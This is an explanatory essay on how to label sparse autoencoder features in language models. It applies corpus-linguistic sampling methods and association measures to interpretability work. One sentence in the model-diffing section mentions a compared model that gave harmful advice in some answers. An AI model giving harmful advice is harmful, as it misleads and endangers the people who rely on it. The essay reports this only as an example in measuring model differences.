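Some apparent errors at low activations may be errors in the test. Bricken and colleagues ran the same analysis on a feature for DNA sequences, using a program that recognised only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The program often disagreed with the feature at low activations. When the team read a grid of examples, all but two of the disagreements were DNA that the program had missed, for instance because of a space between triplets. Other apparent errors may be accidents of training. A second model, identical except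 for its random starting point, produced a matching Arabic feature that was cleaner at activations between 0 and 1. If the stray weak firings reflected something about Arabic, the second feature should have had them to the same degree.

The team says it picked these features because they were easy to analyse. Few features have a label that a program can check at every token, so drawing the same curve for most features requires reading lines.

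### Scoring every part of the range

For the rest of their features, Bricken and colleagues relied on a human reader, co-author Adam Jermyn. They divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal activation intervals and drew examples from them. Jermyn scored the intervals without knowing whether the unit was a feature or a neuron. He first formed a hypothesis about the whole unit, then judged each interval against it. His scores depended on how confident he was in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the output tokens that the unit made more likely.

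He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, two to three for each. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a 0 meant he could not form any hypothesis.

This was in 2023, with one reader and a one-layer model, and later comparisons were less lopsided. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels for features score significantly higher than labels for neurons. But Puri and colleagues found only a modest lead for features on purity, 0.69 against 0.61, when they compared random samples of 1,000 units from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Neurons scored higher on clarity (0.67 against 0.57), which measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the unit. They think many feature labels come close to the right concept but aren't precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. These scores and Jermyn's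 measure different things, but the newer model's neurons were clearly not as uninterpretable as the ones he studied.

The median of 12 counts each interval equally, although an interval near the maximum may contain a handful of firings and the lowest one thousands. Most firings are weak, so a typical firing probably fits its label less well than a typical interval does. Bricken and colleagues corrected for this in the automated version of the test, where Claude predicted activations for 60 short examples per feature. They took half of the examples from across the intervals, then used weights to cancel the resulting excess of firing tokens.

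### Ways to draw the lines

Linguists draw examples at random by default. Wynne (2008), in *Searching and Concordancing*, suggests about 40 lines for a first look, taken either at random or at regular intervals through the list. He warns against accepting the first 40 the software displays, since they may all come from one file. The number varies with the task. For example, RC21 (2025) quotes a lexicographic study whose author closely read 100 random lines for each pair of words.

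Random sampling is less convenient for features, because activations tend to be close to zero. If strong activations are 5% of the total, a random sample of 40 lines will contain two on average, and about one sample in eight will contain none. Researchers have therefore tried to guarantee some lines from each part of the activation range, using two different methods with similar names.

One way to sample across a feature's activation range is to cut the range into bands of equal width, as Bricken and colleagues did, and take the same number of lines from each. This gives strong firings far more than their natural share. The other way is to use quantiles, which are bands containing equal numbers of firings. If there are ten bands, they are called deciles, and the lowest holds the weakest tenth of all firings. Taking the same number of lines from each decile gives the same mix, on average,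 as a random draw, but the mix varies less from sample to sample. A reader who sees that examples were "sampled across the distribution" needs to know which method the researchers used, because the two can produce very different sets of examples.

Inverse-frequency sampling lies between a random draw and equal numbers per band. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used it to label the features of transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate the computation of a whole layer. They divide the activations into 20 bands and give each activation in band b the weight

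w = 1 / n_b^α

where n_b is the number of activations in the band and α is 0.9. They then draw 100 examples with probabilities in proportion to these weights. A whole band has a total weight of n_b × 1/n_b^α, or n_b^(1−α). With α at 0 this is n_b, which is a plain random draw. With α at 1 every band has the same weight, and 0.9 comes close to that. Golimblevskaia and colleagues call their bands quantiles, but true quantiles would all contain the same number of activations and the weights would change nothing. The method has an effect only if the bands are unequal.

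They also record only the highest activation in each passage, so the lower bands leave out weak activations that occur in the same passage as a strong one. Sampling individual tokens avoids this but requires storing many more numbers.

As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of firing strength, so half of a full set of 30 comes from the strongest quartile. Each example ends at the firing token and includes up to 32 tokens before it, so the explainer cannot mistake later words for causes. The scorer uses separate articles, with up to 50 firing examples spread across the quartiles.

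In any scheme, researchers have to set the bands separately for each feature, or at least for each model. Van der Ben and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.1 for one model and 100 for another to decide whether a feature was active.

In *A System for Automating Concordance Line Selection*, Collier (1994) argued that as corpora grew, software would have to pick out the most central lines for the reader. This should be safer than showing a feature's top examples, because a central line represents the others well, while a top activation is an extreme. But Wynne points out that software that keeps one or two examples of each typical pattern removes the repetition readers normally use to judge what is typical. Similarly, a page of feature examples chosen for variety can show which uses exist, but not how common they are. Wynne adds that analysts should tell readers if they have picked lines by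 hand.

### What the choice does to labels

In its July 2024 comparison, EleutherAI gave an explainer, Llama 3 70B, examples of GPT-2 features chosen in several ways: the top 10, 20 or 40; 20 or 40 drawn from the top 200; 10, 20 or 40 drawn from all firings; and a mixture of 20 from the top 200 and 20 from anywhere. Labels based only on top examples were narrow and scored worse than those based on the whole range.

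Paulo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that comparison, repeated it on more than 500 features. They scored each label on 100 firing examples, ten from each decile, and 100 passages where the feature did not fire. Labels written from top examples were better at ruling out the passages where the feature did not fire, but they missed more of the firings, and increasingly so as the firings got weaker. Labels from broader samples also did worse on weaker firings, but the decline was gentler. Random draws and equal draws from each decile gave almost identical scores, as one would expect, because both methods produce the same mix of examples.

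Paulo and colleagues report that top examples tend to produce concise, specific labels, while examples from the whole range sometimes lead to labels too broad to be useful. One of the broad labels they publish begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers most nouns in English. The explainer has to write a single description that fits every line it receives, and if some of the weak lines are noise, a vaguer description is the easiest way to include them.

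A label does best on tests that resemble the examples it was written from, so these scores alone do not show that broad samples are better. EleutherAI remarks that matching the labelling examples to the test examples should raise the score, and both teams drew the test examples on which the feature fires evenly from the deciles. Paulo and colleagues also note that a test on top examples alone would not reveal the weakness of labels written from top examples. The experiments do establish that a label written from the top of the range often fails lower down, and that the usual tests used to miss this.

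The choice of examples in older tests hid this problem. Bills and colleagues scored their explanations on a mixture of top examples and random passages. A sparse feature rarely fires in a random passage, so, as Bricken and colleagues observe, such a mixture mostly tests whether a label can separate large activations from zero. Moderate and weak activations barely affect the score. Puri and colleagues found a related problem in a published set of neuron labels for Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained to do well at simulation. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and worse than average on purity.

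Adding more examples from the top of the activation range does not help much. When Puri and colleagues raised the number of top examples from 5 to 50, the purity of labels for SAE features rose from 0.67 to 0.71 and their clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

The newest evidence is harder to interpret. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that sampling the full range gives a more faithful picture of what a feature does, but their highest scores came from top examples. The two sets of labels also used different corpora, 24 million tokens for the full-range sample and 2.3 billion for the top examples, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the sampling. A fair test would draw both samples from the same corpus. Still, the smaller corpus produced competitive labels, some of them better than those a standard method produced from the larger corpus.

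### Reading in batches

None of these schemes specifies how many lines are enough. Sinclair suggested reading about 30 random lines and noting their patterns, then reading another 30 to look for new ones, and repeating this until a batch adds nothing new.

Simple probability shows what such a batch can establish. If a fraction p of all firings are counterexamples to a label, the chance that n random lines contain none of them is

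(1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, all 30 lines in a batch would fit by chance about 4% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with a batch in which every line fits: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n for more than about 30 lines.

| Random lines read, all fitting the label | Counterexamples could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
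| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The figures hold only if the lines are chosen at random. Even if the top ten activations all fit the label, there could still be any number of counterexamples among the other firings. The lines should also be independent, and 30 firings from one long document are not. A simple remedy is to keep a fixed number of lines per text, which Wynne lists among the standard ways of thinning a concordance.

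Sinclair's stopping rule can end the reading too early. A pattern that accounts for 5% of firings will be absent from a batch of 30 about 21% of the time, so one batch with nothing new is poor evidence that nothing is left. Requiring two such batches in a row lowers the chance of missing such a pattern to under 5%. The analyst can also estimate how much remains unseen, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of patterns that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of lines read. If four patterns have appeared once each in 90 lines, about 4% of firings probably belong to patterns that have not appeared yet.

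At 32 tokens per line, 300 lines for each feature come to fewer than 10,000 tokens, which is little for a current language model. Reading in batches suits a model too, since Morin and Marttinen Larsson found that errors crept in when they put 200 lines in one request. The model could write a label from the first 30 lines, list the lines in the next 30 that do not fit, revise the label and continue. Nobody appears to have tested this routine on features.

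An explainer could read every example of a rare feature, so it would hardly need to choose among them. In the largest autoencoder that Paulo and colleagues examined for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of features per layer fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens, including features that never fired. Wynne describes a selection of concordance lines as "a sample of a sample", since the corpus is itself a sample. Even an explainer that read every line might miss uses that appear in another corpus.

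### Weighting the bands

Random batches let an analyst estimate how often a label fits, while sampling from each band of activation strength ensures that both strong and weak firings appear. An analyst can do both by sampling from each band and then weighting the results by how common that band is.

Take an invented feature whose firings fall into three bands. The weak band holds 80% of them, the middle band 15% and the strong band 5%. A reader checks some lines from each and finds that the label fits 30% of the weak firings, 80% of the middle ones and 98% of the strong ones. The share of all firings that fit is the sum of each band's size multiplied by its rate:

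0.80 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.41

The label fits 41% of firings. The next table shows what a reader would conclude from the unweighted lines under each scheme. The mixed scheme uses quartiles, and the weak band covers the bottom three and a fifth of the top one.

| How the lines are drawn | Weak | Middle | Strong | Label seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
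| Equal numbers from each band | 33% | 33% | 33% | 69% |
| Inverse frequency, α = 0.9 | 38% | 32% | 29% | 66% |
| Ten top examples and five per quartile | 53% | 10% | 37% | 60% |
| Random firings | 80% | 15% | 5% | 41% |

All of these figures describe the same feature and label. A research group that read top examples could report near-perfect accuracy, and another that read random firings could find the label mostly wrong, even if both judged every line correctly. Weighting removes the disagreement for every scheme that includes lines from all three bands. It cannot correct the first row, because that sample has no lines from at least one band.

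The Arabic feature is a milder case. Its label fits 81% of all firings, so judging it by the top examples overstates its accuracy by less than 20 points. The size of this error depends on how many of the firings are weak and how badly the label fits them, and we can't learn either from the top examples alone.

Reading the same number of lines from each band is also an inefficient way to estimate the overall figure. With 20 lines from each band, the weighted estimate of 41% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The margin is about 12 points for 60 random lines, and 11 for 60 lines sampled in proportion to the size of each band (48 weak, 9 middle and 3 strong). Most of the uncertainty lies in the weak band, because it is large and the label fits only some of its lines, so extra reading is most useful there. Equal samples may still be better for discovering the feature's different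 uses, since three strong lines are too few to reveal a pattern. It makes sense to use one sample to write the label and another to test it.

### When strong firings should count for more

However, if weak activations hardly affect what the model does, it may matter little that a label is wrong about them. Bricken and colleagues make this point about the Arabic feature, and argue that interpreting large activations correctly matters most. The decoder multiplies a feature's direction by its activation, so an activation of 10 adds ten times as much to the reconstructed activity as an activation of 1. In a one-layer model, the effect on the output is also almost proportional to the activation.

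The team is more careful about deeper models, where later layers can amplify a small signal or ignore a large one. They describe the case there as resting on conjecture and rules of thumb. Switching the feature off and measuring the change in the output is a more direct test of its effect.

A compromise is to weight each firing by its activation. Bricken and colleagues do this with a graph that they take from earlier work and call an expected value plot, which shows how much of a feature's total activation comes from each level. For the Arabic feature, most of the total comes from text in Arabic script. The same idea gives a single figure for a label:

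weighted fit = (sum of activations at firings that fit) / (sum of all activations)

In the three-band example, suppose that the average activation is 1 in the weak band, 4 in the middle and 10 in the strong. The total activation per 100 firings is then 80 + 60 + 50 = 190. Firings that fit the label contribute 24 + 48 + 49 = 121 of this, so the weighted fit is 64%, between the 41% for a plain count and the 98% for top examples. An analyst can estimate the weighted fit without bands by drawing firings with probability proportional to their activation and calculating the share that fit.

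The weak band still supplies 42% of the total activation because there are so many weak firings. The reply about strong activations therefore justifies giving weak ones less weight, but not ignoring them unless a feature's weak firings are much fewer or much weaker than these. Reading weak firings can also reveal what an average would not show, such as a second use that never produces high activations, like the recipes in the earlier example, though lines that do not fit may also be noise, as Bricken and colleagues suspect of some. EleutherAI found that weak firings tend to be less related to a feature's main meaning, especially in smaller autoencoders, but this tendency across many features may not hold for a particular feature.

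The right weights also depend on how the feature will be used. If a company flags a passage for review whenever the feature fires, each firing counts once and the label describes 41% of the flags. Raising the threshold to the bottom of the middle band increases that figure to 84.5%, and raising it to the bottom of the strong band increases it to 98%. A researcher studying the feature's effect on the output would want the activation-weighted figure, 64%. All of these figures can be calculated from each band's fit, share of firings and average activation, so a label is more useful when those numbers are published with it.

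## Measuring which words go with a feature

Some words recur in any set of lines because they are common everywhere. An analyst who finds "the" near the node in 25 of 30 lines has learned little, while finding "debt" in five may be a real clue. Corpus linguists tell the two apart by comparing how often a word occurs near the node with how often it would occur there by chance. Words that occur there more often than expected by chance are called collocates, and the formulas for making the comparison are called association measures. Dozens of these formulas exist, but almost all use the counts in one small table.

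### The two-by-two table

The table sorts every token in a corpus by whether the feature fires on it and whether it has some property, such as being the word "stop", following "don't", or being in Arabic script.

The Arabic feature is a convenient example, because Bricken and colleagues published two of the three numbers that the table needs: the script's 0.13% share of all tokens and its 81% share of the feature's firings. The third number is the firing rate, and 0.1% is an assumption made for this example. A million tokens would then divide as follows:

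| | Arabic script | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

The top row gives the precision of the label "Arabic script", which is 810 out of 1,000, or 81%. The left column gives its recall, 810 out of 1,300, or about 62%.

Only the recall depends on the assumed firing rate. At a rate of 0.05%, recall would be 31%. The rate cannot be above 0.16%, because the feature would then have to fire on more Arabic tokens than there are. A published correlation suggests that 0.1% is about right. Over 40 million tokens, Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and their test for Arabic script, compared with 0.71 calculated from the table. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the published one accounts for the strength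 of each activation.

### What each measure answers

If the feature had nothing to do with Arabic, 0.13% of its 1,000 firings, or 1.3, would be on tokens in Arabic script, but 810 are. Association measures differ in how they quantify the gap between 810 and 1.3. In the formulas below, a is the number of firings on tokens with the property (810), b is the number of firings on tokens without it (190), and c is the number of tokens with the property on which the feature doesn't fire (490). F is the total number of firings (1,000), W is the total number of tokens with the property (1,300), and N is the number of tokens in the corpus.

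| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Arabic feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(aN / FW) | How many times more often than chance do the two coincide? | 9.3 bits |
| Log-likelihood ratio, G² | 2 Σ O ln(O/E) | How strong is the evidence that they are associated at all? | 10,456 |
| Dice | 2a / (F + W) | How nearly do they cover the same tokens? | 0.70 |
| logDice | 14 + log₂(Dice) | The same, on a scale that ends at 14 | 13.5 |
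| Log ratio | log₂[(a/F) / (c/(N − F))] | How many times more common is the property where the feature fires than where it does not? | 10.7 |
| Delta P, from firing to property | a/F − c/(N − F) | How much does a firing raise the chance of the property? | 0.81 |
| Delta P, from property to firing | a/W − b/(N − W) | How much does the property raise the chance of a firing? | 0.62 |

Church and Hanks (1990) brought pointwise mutual information into dictionary-making with *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. Calculating the score for the Arabic feature requires only the two published shares. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.81 / 0.0013, or about 623, and each bit stands for a doubling, so the score is 9.3 bits. The highest possible score for this property is log₂(1 / 0.0013), or 9.6 bits, which a feature would reach if it fired only on Arabic text.

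G² comes from Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*. It compares two explanations of the counts. Under one, a token has the same chance p of being Arabic whether or not the feature fires. Under the other, the chance is p₁ where the feature fires and p₂ elsewhere. Leaving out a factor that cancels, the probability of finding k Arabic tokens among n is L(p, k, n) = p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), and

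G² = 2[ln L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + ln L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − ln L(p, k₁, n₁) − ln L(p, k₂, n₂)]

Here k₁ is 810 out of 1,000, k₂ is 490 out of 999,000, and p is 0.0013. The shorter formula in the table gives the same result. In that formula, O is the actual count in each of the four inner cells and E is the count expected by chance. If there were no association, G² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of 10,456 is very strong evidence of an association.

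Older tests give wrong answers for rare events, and most words and features are rare. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and a word is equally rare. In a million tokens, the expected number of chance coincidences is 0.01, and the probability of at least one is about 1%. Dunning shows that the normal distribution, which the older tests assume, puts this probability at about 3 in 10²³ for an expected count of 0.01, so a single chance coincidence would look like very strong evidence of an association.

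G² measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association itself. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, it would be ten times as large, although the feature would be no better at detecting Arabic. Researchers have often ranked words by G² anyway. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* described this practice as still controversial about a decade after Dunning's paper. An analyst who tests 50,000 different words against one feature should expect about 2,500 of them to pass 3.84 by chance, so a long list needs a much higher cut-off.

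Dice is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which machine-learning researchers call F1. It leaves out the many tokens where the feature doesn't fire and the property is absent. Adding a million tokens with no Arabic and no firings would leave Dice at 0.70 but raise mutual information by one bit. This makes Dice and logDice easier to compare between corpora with different amounts of irrelevant text.

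Linguists borrowed Delta P from research on how people learn that one event signals another. It subtracts one rate from another, while log ratio divides them. It has two values, one for how much a firing changes the chance of the property and one for how much the property changes the chance of a firing. For the Arabic feature, these almost equal precision and recall, because both the script and the firings are rare. Delta P and precision differ more when the property is common. If 90% of a rare feature's firings are in English and so is 88% of the corpus, the label "English text" has a precision of 90%, but a firing raises the chance of English by only two points.

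### A likelihood ratio for a suspected context

Bricken and colleagues tested tokens for Arabic script using a form of pointwise mutual information between a string of text, s, and a script. By Bayes' rule, this score equals log(P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script)). If a string consists entirely of Arabic characters, the numerator is 1 and the ratio is about 769. If it contains any other character, they set the numerator to one in ten billion, which makes the score strongly negative. For tokens that are only part of a character, they sampled real occurrences and counted how often each token belonged to Arabic text.

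The activation at a token can depend on the tokens before it, so the token's score was the highest among the scores for the token itself and for the longer strings ending at it. The probabilities for DNA and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) were calculated from the alphabet, which gives each letter a chance of 1/4 in a random DNA sequence and each character a chance of 1/64 in random base64. The yes-or-no version of the DNA score had a correlation of 0.8 with the DNA feature's activation.

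This is a strong test of a label because it checks every token in the corpus without a human or model having to judge the examples. But few labels can be tested this way. Bricken and colleagues say it would be difficult for text about fantasy games, for example.

### Why one score cannot replace precision and recall

Two invented features can be compared with the Arabic one. Both respond to Arabic script, and the counts are again per million tokens.

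| Feature | Firings | In Arabic | Precision | Recall | Mutual information | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic feature | 1,000 | 810 | 81% | 62% | 9.3 | 0.70 |
| Narrow feature | 100 | 81 | 81% | 6% | 9.3 | 0.12 |
| Broad feature | 1,690 | 1,053 | 62% | 81% | 8.9 | 0.70 |

The narrow feature has the same mutual information as the Arabic feature even though it misses 94% of Arabic text. The broad feature has the same Dice score as the Arabic feature even though 38% of its firings are errors, compared with 19% for the Arabic feature. A single score is fine for ranking thousands of candidate words, but once an analyst has chosen a label, a reader needs to know both what share of the feature's firings fit the label and what share of the matching text the feature catches. Sketch Engine, a program for searching corpora, offers a score called minimum sensitivity, which is the lower of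 these two shares. It would be 0.62 for both the Arabic feature and the broad one, so it doesn't show the difference in their error rates either.

A feature's label can be right even when its recall is low, because other features may cover the cases it misses. In a random set of examples, Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic feature did not fire on five cases of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When a character takes up two tokens, the main feature typically fires on the second, and yet another feature fires on the first. "Arabic script" therefore describes the group better than it describes any one member. An analyst could test this by rebuilding the table with "any of these features fires" as the top row.

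### Counting at, before and after the firing token

An analyst can fill in the table with different kinds of words, and each choice tests something different. The simplest choice is the token the feature fires on. Suppose the invented feature from the earlier concordance fires 60 times in a million tokens, always on "into", and "into" occurs 1,500 times in all. The label "the word 'into'" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 4%. The word is necessary for the feature to fire but far from sufficient, so something else must determine which cases of "into" make it fire.

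The words before the node are the natural place to look, but the result depends on whether an analyst compares them with all text or with the other 1,440 cases of "into". The figures below are also invented, and are based on "fell" making up 0.01% of all tokens and "went" 0.05%.

| Word just before "into" | Firing lines (60) | Other "into" lines (1,440) | Log ratio against all text | Log ratio against other "into" lines |
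|---|---|---|---|---|
| fell | 15 | 25 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| went | 3 | 90 | 6.6 | −0.3 |

When a feature fires mostly on one word, the right reference is that word's other occurrences, because the word stays the same and only the context varies. Among lines containing "into", "fell" is about 14 times more common where the feature fires than where it doesn't, while "went" is slightly less common. If the reference is all text, "went" also seems closely tied to the feature, because it often comes before "into" whether the feature fires or not.

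Finding the tokens that a feature makes more likely requires a different method, which uses the model's weights instead of counts from text. Bricken and colleagues multiply the feature's direction by the weights that lead from it to the model's output, which gives a number for each token in the vocabulary. They then shift these numbers so that the median is zero. For the Arabic feature, most tokens are near zero, while Arabic characters and the fragments that the model uses to build them form a small group far above it.

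An analyst can make a table from these numbers by sorting vocabulary entries by whether they are among the 50 most promoted tokens and whether they are Arabic. This table counts vocabulary entries rather than tokens in running text, so its precision and recall are not comparable with those in the other tables. The weights can also exaggerate a feature's effect, because the effect may be too small to matter or the feature may fire only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues therefore also set the Arabic feature to zero on real passages and found that the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens.

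*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses weights to find the tokens most closely tied to a feature, then describes them with simple counts, such as the share with the same capitalisation pattern, the share that begin with a space, and the number of different three-letter beginnings. These counts could show that a feature concerns capitalised words or a family of related verbs. They also need to be compared with a reference, because it is not notable that 60% of a feature's tokens begin with a space if 60% of the vocabulary does too.

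### Keyness: firing passages against ordinary text

Keyness applies the same table to whole texts. The rows are a target collection and a reference collection, and the columns are one word and all other words. *Svarna* (2026), a search tool for Modern Greek, uses log ratio this way to list the words most characteristic of one type of text compared with another, such as parliamentary speeches and film subtitles. For a feature, the target would be the passages on which it fires, and the reference would be ordinary text from the same corpus. If the reference came from elsewhere, many of the keywords would reflect differences between the two corpora. Ending each target passage at the firing token also helps, because it excludes words the model had not yet processed.

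Collocates close to the node tend to show a feature's immediate trigger, and keywords from whole passages tend to show its topic. Both can be useful for the same feature.

Log ratio is unreliable for small target collections, which are common. A thousand passages of 32 tokens contain 32,000 tokens. If "receivership" occurs three times there and never in a reference collection of a million tokens, the ratio is infinite, and the word goes to the top of the list because of only three examples. One remedy is to calculate log-odds with a prior, a method that Monroe and colleagues published in 2008 for comparing political speech. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) recommends it for small or unequal collections and uses it to compare the reasons clinicians and language models gave for diagnosing personality disorders.

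The prior adds some imaginary text to both collections, with each word at its normal frequency. If y₁ and y₂ are a word's counts in the target and the reference, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the collections, A the amount of imaginary text and α the word's share of it, then

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − α)]

z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α))

The first line estimates how much more common the word is in the target, and the second divides this by its uncertainty. With 1,000 words of imaginary text, and background rates of two per million for "receivership" and 100 per million for "debt", the results are:

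| Word | Count in firing passages | Count in reference | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receivership | 3 | 0 | 10.7 | 0.5 |
| debt | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 13.4 |

The estimated difference is much larger for "receivership", but it is so uncertain that "debt" has a far higher z-score. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to find which words people prefer when explaining driving decisions in different situations. The passages where a feature fires present the same statistical problem of comparing a small collection with a large one, although neither study is about features.

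### Word lists in place of labels

Puri and colleagues tested whether a plain list of words could replace a written label. They chose the words by TF-IDF, a score from search engines that multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a number that is larger for words found in fewer texts. TF-IDF resembles keyness but does not test whether a difference in frequency could be due to chance. They drew each list from 15 examples that strongly activated the feature. They also listed the ten tokens that each feature promotes most, and compared both kinds of list with the labels on Neuronpedia and with their own model-written labels.

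Clarity and purity mean the same as before. Responsiveness measures how reliably passages that express the concept activate the feature more than other passages do. Faithfulness measures how much changing the feature's activation can increase the concept's presence in the model's output.

| Label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by TF-IDF | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
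| Ten most promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Puri and colleagues' labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The TF-IDF lists were about as clear as the public labels and scored higher on responsiveness, but they had the lowest purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels clearly beat the lists on everything except faithfulness, where the promoted tokens scored highest. This makes sense because the promoted tokens describe the feature's effect on the output, not what activates it.

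Counting needs a better test than this one, which used only fifteen sentences, or about a thousand tokens, all from the top of the activation range. The method also counts every word in a sentence without giving extra weight to the firing token or the words just before it. A list based on hundreds of lines from the whole range, with proper association scores for each position, might do much better. There seems to be no published test of such a list. The list could also be given to an explainer alongside the examples, which might combine the strengths of both.

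### Features that fire together

If the property is "another feature fires on the same token", the table measures how strongly two features are associated. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this for autoencoders of several sizes trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens where both features fire by the number where at least one does:

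J = a / (a + b + c)

This would be 0.54 for the Arabic table. Jaccard always ranks pairs in the same order as Dice, because J = Dice / (2 − Dice). They also compared the number of joint firings with the number expected if the two features were independent, which is proportional to the product of their firing rates.

Many pairs of features fired together less often than chance would predict, and some fired together more often. Features fired together less as the autoencoders grew from 768 features to 49,152. Clarke and colleagues conclude that groups of dependent features are mainly a problem in small autoencoders, whose features are coarse.

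Where such groups exist, they can change what a label should say. In Gemma 2 2B, one group fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One central feature is active in all these expressions, and others are active in particular ones, such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature for "many of", but the "all of" feature is stronger for "almost all of". An analyst who read each feature's examples separately could label them all correctly and still miss that the model represents a range of quantities through the features' relative strengths.

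Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for features that occur in the same document instead of on the same token. They use normalised pointwise mutual information, which divides the ordinary pointwise mutual information by −log₂(a/N). A score of 1 means the two features always occur together, and 0 means they occur together as often as expected by chance. The score for the Arabic table would be 0.90. Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as features for dogs and pets, so the researchers keep only pairs with dissimilar labels.

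To test the method, researchers planted artificial associations in ordinary texts, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The method recovered them, while a language model that read the same texts found them inconsistently and could miss them when the order of the texts changed. In the training data for the language model Tulu 3, the researchers found that features for mathematics in the question went with features for hope in the answer. This was because many solutions ended with the sentence "I hope it is correct", which Tulu 3 had learned to write. An autoencoder with 65,536 features has about two billion possible pairs, so the results need checking. Before trusting a pair, the researchers had a language model relabel the features and judge the texts again.

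### Comparing collections of texts

The same data can show how two collections differ. Jiang and colleagues run all the texts through one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of its features fire at least once in each text. For each feature, they then subtract one collection's percentage of texts from the other's, rather than taking a log ratio, and keep only differences of at least three percentage points. A feature that rose from 0.1% of texts to 1% would not qualify, although it had become ten times as common. This method may be sensible for describing the main differences between two chatbots, but not for finding rare and dangerous behaviour.

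In a comparison of answers from Grok 4 and nine other models, the method showed that Grok 4 more often clarified ambiguous questions (by 20 points) and invited further conversation (by 46). The method found larger differences than two others in which a language model compared the answers directly, and it cost between an eighth and half as much.

A second comparison, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable to features. It improved the direct method and tested both methods on prompts that neither had used to form its conclusions. The two were about equally accurate, but the features led to more superficial descriptions. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the direct method found that one used more tables, while the feature method found that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that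 make up a table. In another test, only the direct method detected that one model's answers were far shorter, with an average of 68 tokens against 496. The advantage Jiang and colleagues reported therefore seems to depend partly on how good the competing method is, although the lower cost is still a reason to use features on large collections.

Kempf and colleagues also explain why a single difference in frequency can mislead. It combines how often a behaviour appears with how reliably it identifies the right model. They report these two measures, which are similar to recall and precision, separately. In one of their tests, the statement that a model gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the answers but identified the right model every time. A behaviour that applied to every answer and identified the right model 51.7% of the time would get the same score.

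Other studies use different measures. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares two texts by calculating the Jaccard index of the sets of features active at the end of each. It includes Serbian sentences in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so the script can change while the language and content stay the same. This kind of comparison could help show whether a feature follows a script or a language, which counts from ordinary text often can't separate. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by how much each contributes, on average, to a classifier's score for a text being AI-generated. In one detector, a feature for brackets and other code punctuation raises the score most, and one for scrambled characters lowers it most. Unlike association scores, these contributions depend on which other features the classifier includes.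 Two features that usually fire together may split the contribution that either would have made alone.

### Patterns that a word list cannot show

The strongest reason to distrust word counts is that many features may not depend on particular words, but on a grammatical construction, a position in the text, or a meaning spread over a whole paragraph. Clarke and colleagues found a group of five features in GPT-2 Small that fire mostly inside links to social media sites, on tokens of one or two characters. Their combined activity tracks how far the token is from the start of the last part of the link. A list of the tokens they fire on would be a jumble of letters and digits, and no association measure would show that the features track position in a web address.

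Corpus linguists have the same difficulty with grammar, which they handle by counting categories instead of words. Their most developed method is collostructional analysis, which treats a construction as the node. To study the pattern in "give someone something", an analyst counts how often each verb appears in the pattern and how often it appears elsewhere, then puts the counts in a two-by-two table. "Give" gets a very high score and "make" a low one, although both verbs are common.

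The analyst would first run a program that tags each token with its grammatical role, then use the tags as properties. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire 10,000 times in a corpus of a million tokens, with 9,300 of those firings on passive participles, such as "taken" in "the photo was taken". The corpus contains 12,000 passive participles in total. The word "taken" appears 300 times, and the feature fires on 150 of these.

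| Property | Precision | Recall | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
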